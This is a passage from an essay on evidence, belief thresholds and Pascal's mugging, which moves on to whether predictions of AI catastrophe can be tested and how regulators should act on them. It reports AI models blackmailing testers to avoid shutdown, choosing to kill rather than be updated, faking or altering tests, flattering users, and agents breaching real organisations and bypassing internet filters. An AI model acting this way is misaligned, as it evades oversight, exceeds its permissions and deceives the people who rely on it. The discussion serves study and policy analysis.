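So Jeffrey's advice is good, but nobody can follow it completely. Under the limit Magnus set for James, the pathologist may consider the harm each kind of mistake would do, but not his own hope that dioxin is safe.

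### Particle physics and drug safety

Particle physicists demand five sigma before they announce a discovery because they look for new particles in so many places that chance alone will often produce a bump somewhere. They have also seen many three-sigma signals vanish when more data came in, and waiting another year does little harm.

People who monitor drug safety can't wait for five-sigma evidence. In July 1999, after 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction, American health officials advised doctors to stop giving infants a new vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Later studies confirmed the link and put the risk at about one case per 10,000 infants. If the officials had waited for five sigma, many more infants might have been harmed.

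The officials took evidence no less seriously than the physicists did. If a vaccine must be at least 99 per cent likely to be safe, then any chance of serious harm above 1 per cent is enough to stop its use. The regulator may seem credulous to someone who hears only about the 1 per cent threshold for harm.

### Extraordinary claims

Carl Sagan popularised the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. If "extraordinary" means having a very low prior probability, the saying follows from Bayes' rule and doesn't set a second standard for claims that scientists find strange. To reach a probability of 90 per cent, a claim that starts at even odds needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, while one that starts at odds of one to a million needs a ratio of nine million.

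In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos, which are very light particles, had travelled from Switzerland to Italy slightly faster than light. The result was six sigma, more than enough for a discovery, but most physicists still didn't believe it. Six sigma ruled out chance but not faulty equipment. Suppose a physicist thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that neutrinos could do this, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that a hidden fault would produce such a result. The likelihood ratio would then be about 1,000, which would raise the probability only to about 0.1 per cent. The team later traced the result mainly to a loose fibre-optic cable.

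Richard Price, the Welsh minister who published Bayes's work, raised an apparent counterexample in the eighteenth century. When a newspaper reports that a particular ticket has won a lottery, readers rightly believe it, even though the odds against that ticket were enormous. Suppose that there are ten million tickets and that the newspaper gets the winner right 99 per cent of the time. If another ticket had won, the chance of the newspaper printing this number would be about one in a billion, because it would have to make a mistake and also happen to print this number rather than any other wrong one. An ordinary report is therefore extraordinary evidence in the relevant sense, and readers can be 99 per cent confident that it is true. A friend who says that his own ticket has won is much less convincing, because someone who was joking would also name his own ticket.

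The saying leaves open which claims are extraordinary. A Christian who already believes in a God who performs miracles will give the resurrection a higher prior probability than an atheist would, and each has to defend that prior. A claim isn't extraordinary just because it is untestable or important. For example, a diagnosis of a common but fatal disease is momentous, but a routine blood test may be enough to support it.

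### Pascal's wager

The threshold formula also implies that acting on a claim can be worthwhile even when it is very probably false, if the gain from being right is, say, a million times the loss from being wrong. Pascal took this to its limit in the seventeenth century. As James paraphrases the argument, we can't determine by reason whether God exists, so we should consider what we stand to gain or lose. A person who bets on God and wins gains eternal happiness, and one who bets on God and loses gives up something finite at most. Everyone should therefore bet on God, because an infinite reward multiplied by any chance above zero is still infinite.

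Pascal offered a reason to seek belief, not evidence that God exists, so someone can accept his whole argument and still think God probably doesn't exist.

James imagined the Mahdi writing a letter that promised infinite happiness to everyone who accepted him. He said the letter would leave Protestants unmoved, even though it used Pascal's logic, because the Mahdi was a dead hypothesis to them. But a Protestant who feels no inclination to believe in the Mahdi could still think there is one chance in a million that he is genuine, which is enough for Pascal's argument. The French philosopher Denis Diderot had already said that an imam could argue the same way as Pascal. According to this many-gods objection, if several gods each reward only their own followers, betting on any of them has infinite expected value, so the wager doesn't tell us which to choose.

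The Australian philosopher Alan Hájek has raised a related problem. Suppose I toss a coin and go to mass only if it lands heads. Half of an infinite value is still infinite, so tossing the coin is as good as going. Even having a beer tonight is as good, since there is some chance that I will come to believe afterward.

George Schlesinger proposed that when several options all have infinite expected value, people should pick the one most likely to win the reward. This rules out the coin and the beer. But anyone who uses the wager then has to ask which god is most likely to exist and whom he would reward. Pascal hoped to avoid such questions, and a person who can answer them has less need of the wager.

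### Pascal's mugging

The philosopher Nick Bostrom removed the infinity in a short dialogue, "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), based on a problem that Yudkowsky had described two years earlier. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon promises Pascal that if he hands over his wallet, the mugger will come back tomorrow with something worth much more. When Pascal doubts him, the mugger raises the offer. Finally he claims to have magical powers and promises a fantastic number of extra days of happy life. Pascal doesn't believe him, but calculates that the offer is worth taking and hands over the wallet.

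Suppose the wallet is worth one happy day, and Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion (10^15) that the mugger is telling the truth. If the mugger promises 10^18 happy days, paying has an expected value of 1,000 days. If Pascal lowers his credence, the mugger can add zeros to the promise, and he can do this faster than Pascal can find reasons to doubt him.

Philosophers have proposed several solutions. One is to assume a limit to how good anything can be for Pascal, so that the extra zeros eventually stop mattering. But someone whose values have such a limit will give up almost any further benefit to avoid a slight risk when she is near it.

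Another option is to ignore very small probabilities. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested treating any probability below one in 10,000 as zero. His reason was that a healthy man of 56 does not worry about dying within a day, though Buffon estimated the chance at about one in 10,000. However, small risks add up. The chance of a fatal crash on any one car journey is far below Buffon's limit, but people who never wear seat belts for that reason are making a mistake.

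Robin Hanson, an American economist, suggested a solution to Yudkowsky's version, in which the mugger threatens to kill a vast number of people. Very few people can ever decide the fate of a trillion others, so the prior probability that Pascal is one of them should shrink as the number of people threatened grows, cancelling out the larger stakes. His solution doesn't cover Bostrom's version, in which the extra days all go to Pascal. It could also make Pascal refuse to believe the mugger even after seeing good evidence of magical powers.

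Pascal could also reply that refusing might bring an equally vast reward. Perhaps a different magician rewards people who don't give in to muggers. This reply resembles the many-gods objection, and it is probably his best one, because nobody can judge which of two such stories is more probable. But it works only if their probabilities are almost exactly equal. If the mugger's story were even slightly more probable, paying would have the higher expected value.

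Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown why a tidy solution is hard to find. Suppose someone with a guaranteed prize is offered one ten times as large in exchange for a 1 per cent cut in the chance of winning. Most people would accept, and it seems reasonable to keep accepting the same offer. After 1,000 such trades the prize is unimaginably large, but the chance of winning it is about one in 23,000, and further trades bring it ever closer to zero. To avoid this, a person must at some point turn down a huge improvement because of a tiny extra risk, or else deny that a series of improvements makes the last gamble better than the first. Some philosophers, including Hayden Wilkinson, conclude that we should take the last gamble despite its tiny chance of success.

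### Must belief and action have the same threshold?

Pascal hands over his wallet without believing the mugger, so whichever repair is right, the mugging is a problem about how to act. The shipowner's case shows the same gap between belief and action at ordinary odds. Suppose good evidence makes him 95 per cent confident that his ship is sound, which may be enough for him to believe it. If a survey costs £100 and a wreck would be as bad as losing £100,000, the survey is worth paying for whenever its chance of preventing a wreck is above one in a thousand. With a 5 per cent chance that the ship is unsound, he should have it surveyed.

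Some philosophers deny that a person can be justified in believing something she can't reasonably act on. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath (2002) imagine a traveller in Boston who asks a stranger whether the next train stops at the small stations on the way to Providence. The stranger says it does. If the traveller is merely curious, this seems a good enough reason to believe it. If her career depends on reaching one of those stations quickly, she should check. Fantl and McGrath conclude that in the second case she isn't yet justified in believing what the stranger told her, because she can't reasonably act on it without checking. By this standard, the shipowner isn't justified in believing that his ship is sound until he could reasonably let it sail without a survey.

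Holley (2014), in *Practical Considerations and Evidence In James's Permission To Believe*, also thinks the standard for belief depends on what a person has to do. But on Holley's reading of James, a pressing need to decide can make weaker evidence good enough. The widow's need would then lower the standard, unlike the traveller's, which raises it. Rinard, who judges beliefs by their results, would not separate the two standards either.

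Their views have an odd consequence in the case of the ship. Suppose a clerk in the shipowner's office has seen the same records but has no decision to make. On Fantl and McGrath's view, the clerk is entitled to believe that the ship is sound and the owner is not, but the owner would be entitled to believe it too if he sold the ship that afternoon. It is simpler to say that both men are 95 per cent confident, and that only the owner has to decide whether to let the emigrants board.

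## Are predictions of AI catastrophe unfalsifiable?

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who imagined the spaceship that flies beyond our reach, and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Their main claim is that if anyone uses methods like today's to build a superintelligence, an AI smarter than humans at everything, then everyone on Earth will die.

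Most of an AI's behaviour comes from training rather than from code written line by line. Programmers use a procedure called gradient descent to adjust the billions of numbers in a neural network until its outputs score well. Nobody understands the numbers well enough to explain why the network does one thing and not another. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that an AI that scores well in training won't necessarily want what its developers want. They compare this to evolution, which "trained" our ancestors to pass on their genes but produced people who like ice cream and use birth control. They think a superintelligence's preferences would be just as hard to foresee, and that it would kill us as a side effect of pursuing them. They also think there will be only one try, because engineers can test their ideas only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and those ideas must then work the first time on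 an AI that could.

### The charge

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that no evidence could count against this theory. They run an AI company called Mechanize, and they open the essay by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world.

They ask for a theory of AI training that has passed tests on existing systems, not for an actual hostile superintelligence, which they agree would be unreasonable. They found practically no research in the chapter that should supply this theory. It contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company training an AI called Mink. If the theory makes predictions only about future superintelligences, they say, it is "functionally unfalsifiable".

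Barnett and colleagues also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares can explain away any evidence. Millions of people talk to AIs every day, and hardly anyone catches one planning to kill people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that companies train AIs to sound friendly, so friendly talk shows little about what happens inside them. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither today's language models nor how easy it would be to make them behave well, yet have always said afterward that their theory fitted the new evidence. Popper made the same complaint about the later Marxists.

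Finally, they say the book's method is closer to theology than to science because it relies on long chains of abstract reasoning about ultrapowerful beings that don't exist, explains its concepts through parables, and ends in either salvation or doom. This describes the book's style more than any error in it. Physicists who believe in a multiverse also reason at length about things nobody has seen, and whether they are right to do so depends on how well they can support each step.

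Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes the related objection that the book offers thought experiments instead of the extraordinary evidence its extraordinary claim needs. The claim is extraordinary if we compare AI with other technologies, none of which has killed everyone, but less so if we compare a superintelligence with the arrival of humans, which went badly for many other species. Neither comparison is close enough to settle how probable the claim is before we consider the specific evidence for it.

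### Could anyone test the prediction?

Strictly speaking, people could falsify the book's central claim by building a superintelligence and surviving. But they could never confirm it, because nobody would be left to do so. This is the reverse of Hick's Celestial City, which travellers could confirm by arriving but could never refute. The claim also needs a deadline, because otherwise a defender could always say that the superintelligence was waiting to act, even if people were still alive ten years after someone built it.

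A claim that nobody can safely test in advance may still be true. Suppose an engineer says that a rope bridge will collapse if an elephant walks onto it. A thousand villagers could cross safely without showing that she is wrong, and she may have good evidence for her claim if she has tested pieces of the same rope. Barnett and colleagues could accept all of this, since they are in effect asking Yudkowsky and Soares for evidence like the rope tests.

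People can even bet on human extinction, provided the person predicting it is paid first, since he couldn't collect afterwards. Two readers discussed such a bet in the comments under Barnett and colleagues' essay. The pessimist would receive $1,000 now and pay back $2,000, plus interest, in 2035. He would come out ahead on average if there were a better than even chance that by then everyone will be dead or too rich to care about the money. The other reader saw about a 25 per cent chance of not being repaid for reasons unrelated to advanced AI, so the terms would also have to reflect his trust in the pessimist. Such a bet tests how confident people are now, long before anyone can find out who is right.

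Defenders of the book can also say that the charge applies equally to optimistic predictions. Nobody can test in advance whether a superintelligence will be safe, so if we reject the prediction of doom for being untestable, we should reject the prediction of safety too.

One answer is that the optimists' theory can be tested more often before the final outcome is known. *Alignment will happen by default*, an essay defending the optimistic view, claims that as companies train their AIs harder and the AIs get smarter, they become better at doing what their developers intend. Any new model could turn out to be a counterexample. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to good behaviour in present-day AIs, so fewer observations could count against their theory. Their prediction that everyone will die also rules out more than its denial does, since the denial is compatible with anything from paradise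 to a disaster with survivors. A critic can therefore reject their prediction without claiming that all will go well.

This answer seems right about today's AIs but not about the last step. The behaviour of an AI that couldn't have killed everyone doesn't show what it would do if it could, just as the villagers haven't shown that the bridge will hold an elephant. To be confident of safety, an optimist has to assume that powerful systems will behave as well as weak ones, and he can't test that assumption in advance any more than Yudkowsky and Soares can test theirs.

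### Judging the argument by its premises

Each side can still examine the other's premises. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews the book by examining its premises. Some of them concern how training works, which people can study now.

Barnett and colleagues think AI developers do get what they train for, and they object most strongly to the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain far less information than its brain and nothing that it learns during its life. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts every number in the network directly. They think this resembles how a child learns, and they point out that someone raised in a culture that considers lending at interest immoral will almost always come to agree.

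A commenter on the essay replied that developers control much less than this suggests. Gradient descent changes every number, but only to improve a score that the developers choose, often by trial and error. In a point-by-point reply to the essay, S.K. answered the lending example by noting that many cultures have taught that sex outside marriage is wrong, yet plenty of people raised in them have had it anyway.

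Barnett and colleagues are right that gradient descent shapes behaviour during training much more finely than evolution could. But two networks can score equally well in training and still behave differently in situations that training didn't include. Researchers can measure how often this happens, but they can't infer it from either analogy.

The other disputed premise is that there will be only one try. Barnett and colleagues reply that power comes in degrees. Microsoft is too powerful for anyone simply to switch off, but it can't take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar stage, in which people can notice problems and fix them, as engineers did with cars and planes. They say language models have already become much more obedient this way between GPT-1, OpenAI's first, and GPT-5.

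Gradual progress helps only with faults that people notice. S.K. cites *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company improves its AIs step by step, but its researchers miss an early fault because they can't read the AI's reasoning. S.K. also thinks that leading AIs can probably already tell when someone is testing them. An AI that behaved well only while it was weak or under observation would pass every test until it was too powerful for the tests to matter. This is possible, but as with the poisoned cookies, no one should think it likely without some evidence.

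Yudkowsky answered part of the charge long before he wrote the book. In the post *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, he said that he tries to ask which outcomes are possible and which are ruled out, rather than what will happen. He thought that little about the future is certain and most details are unpredictable. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a timetable. A beginner can predict that she will lose to a chess grandmaster without predicting the moves. But she knows this because grandmasters have beaten thousands of beginners, and nobody has observed a superintelligence competing with humans.

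### Are the AIs' drives alien or human?

Yudkowsky and Soares give a fuller answer in the book's online supplement, under the heading *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* An AI that truly wants to help and an AI with strange drives that usually lead it to be helpful will behave alike in ordinary conversation. People have to look at unusual cases and at AIs under pressure to tell them apart. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour that they say look "just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts". Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are rare and distinctly human.

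The first item is Claude Opus 4, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in May 2025. When testers gave an early version instructions that invited scheming, it lied about its goals, forged legal documents and tried to write malware that could spread by itself. Anthropic reported that the final version very occasionally tried to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down, when it had no ethical way to prevent this and had been told to consider the long-term consequences for its goals. The second item is another Anthropic experiment, in which nine out of ten models were willing to kill a person in an invented scenario rather than accept being updated.

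Both sides can explain these results. An AI with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being shut down, since it could not pursue the goal afterward. But these AIs learned from human writing, which is full of cornered characters who threaten people, and the testers put them in a similar story. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves write that the nine models "showed (or at least acted out)" a willingness to kill. The tests show that models can produce such behaviour, but are poor evidence about where the behaviour comes from.

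The third item, cheating on code, fits the book better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another Anthropic model, sometimes made a program pass its tests by writing in the expected answers or changing the tests. One user reported that it apologised when he caught it, then cheated again where he was less likely to notice. Students do this too, but nobody needs a theory of human or alien motives to explain it. If training rewards passing tests, and faking a pass is easier than writing a good program, some AIs will learn to fake it.

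Engineers knew about this problem before MIRI existed. One commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay cites a 1998 paper, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point, collecting the reward on each lap. The commenter concludes that Yudkowsky and MIRI deserve no credit for predicting such failures. That may be true, but who thought of the theory first doesn't affect how well the evidence supports it.

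The fourth item is Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In 2025, Grok began praising Nazism and called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues note that Hitler was human. S.K. replies that xAI had apparently told Grok only that it shouldn't avoid politically incorrect claims it could support, and that almost no ordinary person would respond to that by playing Hitler. S.K. seems right that this is an odd reaction, but what Grok said was familiar human bigotry. The episode mainly shows that a small change in an AI's instructions can have a large unintended effect.

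The last two items are flattery and delusion. After an update in 2025, ChatGPT began to flatter its users absurdly, and several chatbots encouraged people who were losing touch with reality. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a chatbot will say, if asked, that encouraging a delusion is harmful, and may then do it anyway. They take this as early evidence that an AI can know what kindness requires without acting on it. People also do things they know are wrong, so this doesn't show that the AI's motives are alien. S.K. blames training that rewarded the model for pleasing users. Barnett and colleagues' slogan is true here, since the developers got what they trained for, but Yudkowsky and Soares are also right that the developers didn't want it.

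Some of the supplement's other examples look less human. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to "protect" them. S.K. adds that several models have shown an unexplained fascination with spirals. These habits are odd, but nobody has shown that a fascination with spirals would lead an AI to do much harm.

Human motives would not be very reassuring in a superintelligence anyway. Torquemada, for example, had entirely human motives. Another commenter wrote that a single superintelligent person would probably bring disaster too, because he would want things that other people don't. Strange motives need not be dangerous if they include a firm respect for limits. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* addresses the worry that AIs may be too alien to be safe. The book's argument depends more on whether an AI would stop when its goal conflicts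 with what people permit.

### What did each side predict?

To use these incidents as evidence, we need to know how probable each theory made them before they happened. Neither side published figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose one theory holds that training mostly gives AIs the motives their developers intend, a second that AIs pick up ordinary human motives, including bad ones, from human writing, and a third that training creates strange drives. Someone in 2024 gives the first two theories a 40 per cent chance each of being true and the third 20 per cent. She thinks the chance that a leading coding model will regularly fake its tests is 30 per cent on the first theory, 80 on the second and 90 on the third.

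The likelihood ratio between strange drives and intended motives is 90 divided by 30, or 3. Between strange drives and human motives it is 90 divided by 80, or about 1.1. When she learns about Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating, her credence in intended motives falls from 40 to about 19 per cent, while human motives rise from 40 to about 52 per cent and strange drives from 20 to about 29 per cent. So Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the cheating counts against the view that it is easy to make AIs nice, but it hardly favours strange drives over human motives. She also shouldn't treat flattery as separate evidence of the same strength, because both behaviours may come from rewarding the wrong thing.

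Good behaviour should also be weighed by how likely each side would have thought it beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI with strange drives would still be friendly in ordinary use, because its developers trained it to be. If they would have put the chance of this at 90 per cent before anyone had built a chatbot, and someone who thinks AIs acquire the motives their developers intend would have said 100, the friendliness we see counts only slightly against their view. If they would have said 30 per cent, it counts against their view by a factor of more than three, and raising their figure afterward doesn't change that. Barnett and colleagues suspect that they have raised it, but this is hard to tell without a record of what they expected.

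The cookies are a less helpful comparison. We trust the coworker because we have known many people who baked for their colleagues, and almost none of them were poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience of how AIs behave once they become powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI playing a sea captain doesn't turn into one, so an AI playing a kind assistant may not be kind. This makes the AI's kind behavior weak evidence that it is kind, but it isn't evidence that the AI is hostile. Their near certainty that a superintelligence would kill us therefore has to come from the rest of their theory.

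### The agent incidents of 2026

Barnett and colleagues also wrote that if the theory were true, we would expect people to have caught AIs plotting to kill everyone. S.K. replied that no existing AI could take over or survive without humans, so none would gain anything by trying. This reply is reasonable, but if AIs develop goals that override their instructions, we should expect some of them to break smaller rules first.

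In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, AI agents made by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents are AIs that carry out long tasks by themselves using tools such as code and web browsers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from each other, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to learn how the test's scoring worked.

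Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). In September, an agent that OpenAI was training got around a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026).

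These incidents are evidence that AIs will sometimes pursue a goal past the limits people set for them. They count against the claim that more training simply makes AIs better at following their developers' intentions. They also weaken the objection that the earlier examples came from invented scenarios, because the intrusions affected real organisations. However, some of the intrusions resulted partly from badly designed tests.

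Barnett and colleagues can fairly say that the attack on Hugging Face fits their view. They had named reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task properly, as one of the most plausible future risks because existing AIs already did it. Agents that break into a company to find out how a test works seem to be doing something similar on a much larger scale. People also noticed the problem and responded, as Barnett and colleagues would expect, but they noticed it late. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI couldn't start learning from the failure until 20 July, when it found that its own agents were probably responsible.

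The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone. In METR's account, the agents were trying to work out how a scoring system worked, not to kill people. Suppose someone had thought there was a 60 per cent chance that advanced AIs would pursue goals past their permitted limits and, if they did, a 20 per cent chance that one would become powerful enough to kill everyone and would do so. That gives a 12 per cent chance of extinction by this route. If the incidents raise the first figure to 90 per cent, the result rises to 18 per cent. The second figure depends on how capable AIs become and whether developers can correct them, and a break-in at Hugging Face provides little evidence about either.

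Both sides could make the next incident more informative by writing down now how often they expect agents to exceed their permissions over the next two years, and whether they expect this to become more or less common as the agents get more capable. Barnett and colleagues should expect developers to reduce it by correcting each version. Yudkowsky and Soares could expect these corrections to hide the problem more often than they remove it, but then they would need to say how an outsider could tell whether it was hidden or removed.

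### Hope, fear and attachment

Each side can also suspect the other of believing what suits it. Barnett and colleagues run a company that needs people to keep developing AI. If building more capable AIs were wrong, they would have to give up their work and perhaps a great deal of money. Developers of the largest AIs have the same reason to hope that their products can be made safe.

Yudkowsky and Soares have interests too. MIRI pays their salaries from donations by people who think the issue is important. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) said that it had spent most of its first two decades on technical research and had since turned to raising the alarm. In *What are your incentives and conflicts of interest, as authors?*, Soares and Yudkowsky say that their advance paid for publicity, that the royalties go to MIRI, and that they would be ecstatic to discover that they were wrong. They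 no doubt mean it, but they have argued for this danger for many years, and it is painful for anyone to admit to having devoted a career to a mistake. Fear can also influence judgment. A frightened person who hears that a chatbot has threatened someone may believe it intended to kill, when a calmer person would think it was imitating a thriller.

The rest of us also have motives to believe or disbelieve these predictions. Reviewing the book for the Guardian in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), Shariatmadari wrote that "we have every incentive to disbelieve" its arguments. Few people want to think that their children will die young, though some may enjoy believing that they live at the most important moment in history.

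The test for desire applies to all of these feelings. A founder who hopes that AI is safe would probably hope so whether or not it was, so the likelihood ratio for his hope is close to 1. Someone who has spent twenty years warning about AI would also be about as afraid in either case. Investors' hope and researchers' fear are therefore little evidence of whether AI is safe. Testimony is stronger evidence when someone has changed his mind against his interests, because his interests don't explain the change. A founder who closed a profitable company because he had come to think its work dangerous would be a better witness than one who kept it open, though he could still be mistaken.

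Shariatmadari notes that Yudkowsky once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". That failed prediction is a good reason to give his confidence less weight when he offers no argument for it. But Shariatmadari also points out that a person who keeps predicting doom may eventually be right.

None of this refutes anyone's argument. Suppose a shipwright who will earn £500 if Clifford's shipowner orders repairs tells him that the hull is rotten. The fee is a good reason not to take the shipwright's word for it, but the owner can check by pushing a knife into a plank. If the blade sinks in, the shipwright was right, however much he wanted the money. Similarly, anyone can check whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet faked its tests, or whether gradient descent gives developers as much control as Barnett and colleagues say, without asking who benefits from the answer.

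A speaker's motives matter more when people can't check their claims. Only a specialist can judge some claims about neural networks, and nobody can yet inspect a superintelligence, so most readers have to rely partly on someone's word. They should ask what the speaker would have said if the truth had been different, and what the speaker has left out, since a biased person can mislead people using only true facts. For example, a shipwright may show a ship's owner one rotten plank without mentioning the forty sound ones, while the owner's clerk, who wants the ship to sail on time, may show him the sound planks and leave out the rotten one.

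## What should be done about AI claims that cannot be tested in time?

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before anyone knows whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right, just as Clifford's shipowner has to decide whether to sail even if he can't tell which of his advisers to believe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but researchers need time to find out how it affects people. A government that acts too early may adopt useless or harmful rules, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which doesn't recommend any policies.

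Governments have made the mistake of acting too soon as well as the mistake of acting too slowly. In 1976, after a new flu virus killed a soldier in New Jersey, American officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and vaccinated about 45 million people. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine gave roughly one recipient in 100,000 a disorder that can cause paralysis. The government acted too slowly on tobacco. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should do nothing without "reasonably positive evidence", a year after the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men.

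Bengio and colleagues find solid evidence of some harms from AI, such as those from AI-generated media, but have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for dangers that future AIs might pose. They judged that the AIs of 2025 were not capable enough to escape human control. They added that models had become more likely to detect when they were being tested, so developers could miss a dangerous ability.

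In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help beginners make biological weapons, so they added extra safeguards when they released them. As the threshold formula implies, they only had to think the chance of a model helping someone make a weapon was high enough to justify the safeguards, even if they didn't believe it would happen.

### Evidence first, or rules that produce evidence?

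In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 colleagues called for AI policy based on science. They wrote that the risks behind policies that commit governments heavily "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They also wanted research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what existing technology makes possible. If a chatbot gives only instructions that anyone can find with a search engine, banning it will do little good. A high standard need not mean experiments. Health officials usually look for randomised trials, but officials who set economic policy also use theoretical forecasts.

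Casper and colleagues reply that a government that waits for such evidence may never get it, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Evidence of a disaster can also arrive all at once. The space shuttle Challenger exploded at the start of its tenth mission, after nine successful flights had made engineers less inclined to listen to warnings.

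They also say that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries asked for more evidence in order to delay regulation. They print remarks about tobacco, climate change and AI with the subject blanked out, and it is hard to tell which remark is about which subject. But someone with good reasons to ask for more evidence would use much the same words. Their historical examples are also all dangers that turned out to be real, whereas officials who had demanded more evidence in 1976 would have been right.

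Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, as a ban on an ingredient limits what food companies may sell. Process regulation governs how they do it, like a rule that food must carry a nutrition label. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process regulation, because process rules can reduce the ignorance. They list 15 process policies, including a register of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

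Developers may object that this is a burden and that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading companies have already promised to do much of it, and that the information will lead to stricter rules only if it convinces people that they are needed. The second answer is good, but the first is weaker because a small company may find an outside assessment expensive even if OpenAI doesn't.

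The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Bommasani and several of his co-authors have since urged governments to encourage testing before release, monitor harms afterward and protect outside researchers from legal action. They have also acknowledged that industries misused calls for evidence in the past. Neither side thinks governments should simply wait, but the two could still disagree about whether to restrict AI before the new evidence arrives.

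### When is it worth waiting for evidence?

A rough calculation shows what that disagreement depends on. Suppose a regulator fears that a new kind of AI will cause a disaster costing £1,000 million. She can ban it now, which would certainly prevent the disaster but lose £100 million in benefits. Or she can spend £5 million on a test that reveals whether the disaster is coming, and ban the AI only if it is. The table gives the expected cost of each choice in millions of pounds.

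| Choice | If the chance of disaster is 5 per cent | If it is 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50 | 200 |
| Ban the AI now | 100 | 100 |
| Test, if the result always comes in time | 10 | 25 |
| Test, if the result comes too late half the time | 32.5 | 115 |

If the danger is small, a regulator should pay for the test even though the result may come too late. If the danger is larger and results are often late, she should ban the AI without waiting. So two people can agree about the value of evidence and still disagree about a ban, because one expects the test to give a warning in time and the other doesn't. The regulator might do better still with a temporary ban until she has the result.

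No test could show whether AI will kill everyone, but researchers can test parts of that claim. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks it into four steps. An AI would have to do something dangerous, the harm would have to spread, people would have to fail to stop it, and the survivors would have to be unable to recover. Each step needs its own evidence. Engineers can study whether an operator notices a misbehaving agent in time to stop it, but they know much less about whether scattered groups of people would survive the worst an AI could do.

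### What a study permits researchers to say

Regulators need to know what such evidence shows before they can use it. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) argues that many studies describing AI failures in human terms, such as deception or self-preservation, claim too much. In one study, models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when instructed to allow it, and the researchers connected this with self-preservation. Others later found that ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task explained much of the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues also rescored one set of answers using different automated judges and cut-off points, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent.

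They distinguish three levels of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows how often a model does something in a particular setting, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. This can be enough to justify monitoring, further research or a public note about the fault. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably causes harm in realistic conditions, for example by misleading users, which strengthens the case for regulation or limits on release.

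Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why a behaviour happens. To get it, researchers must change the suspected cause and see whether the behaviour changes too. Gupta and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which researchers removed one direction in models' internal activity. The models then stopped refusing harmful requests but did about as well as before on general tests. Gupta and colleagues hold that nobody should say a model intends to deceive without this level of evidence. They also think it suits a safety argument that has to hold in unfamiliar conditions.

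They say that the framework is "not a bar" that a claim must clear before anyone acts on it. Behavioural evidence already justifies measures like those that Casper and colleagues propose, and how much evidence a decision needs depends partly on which mistake would be worse. They object only when researchers describe uncertain evidence as settled. A regulator can therefore restrict a model because it might be deceptive, but she should make clear that this is uncertain.

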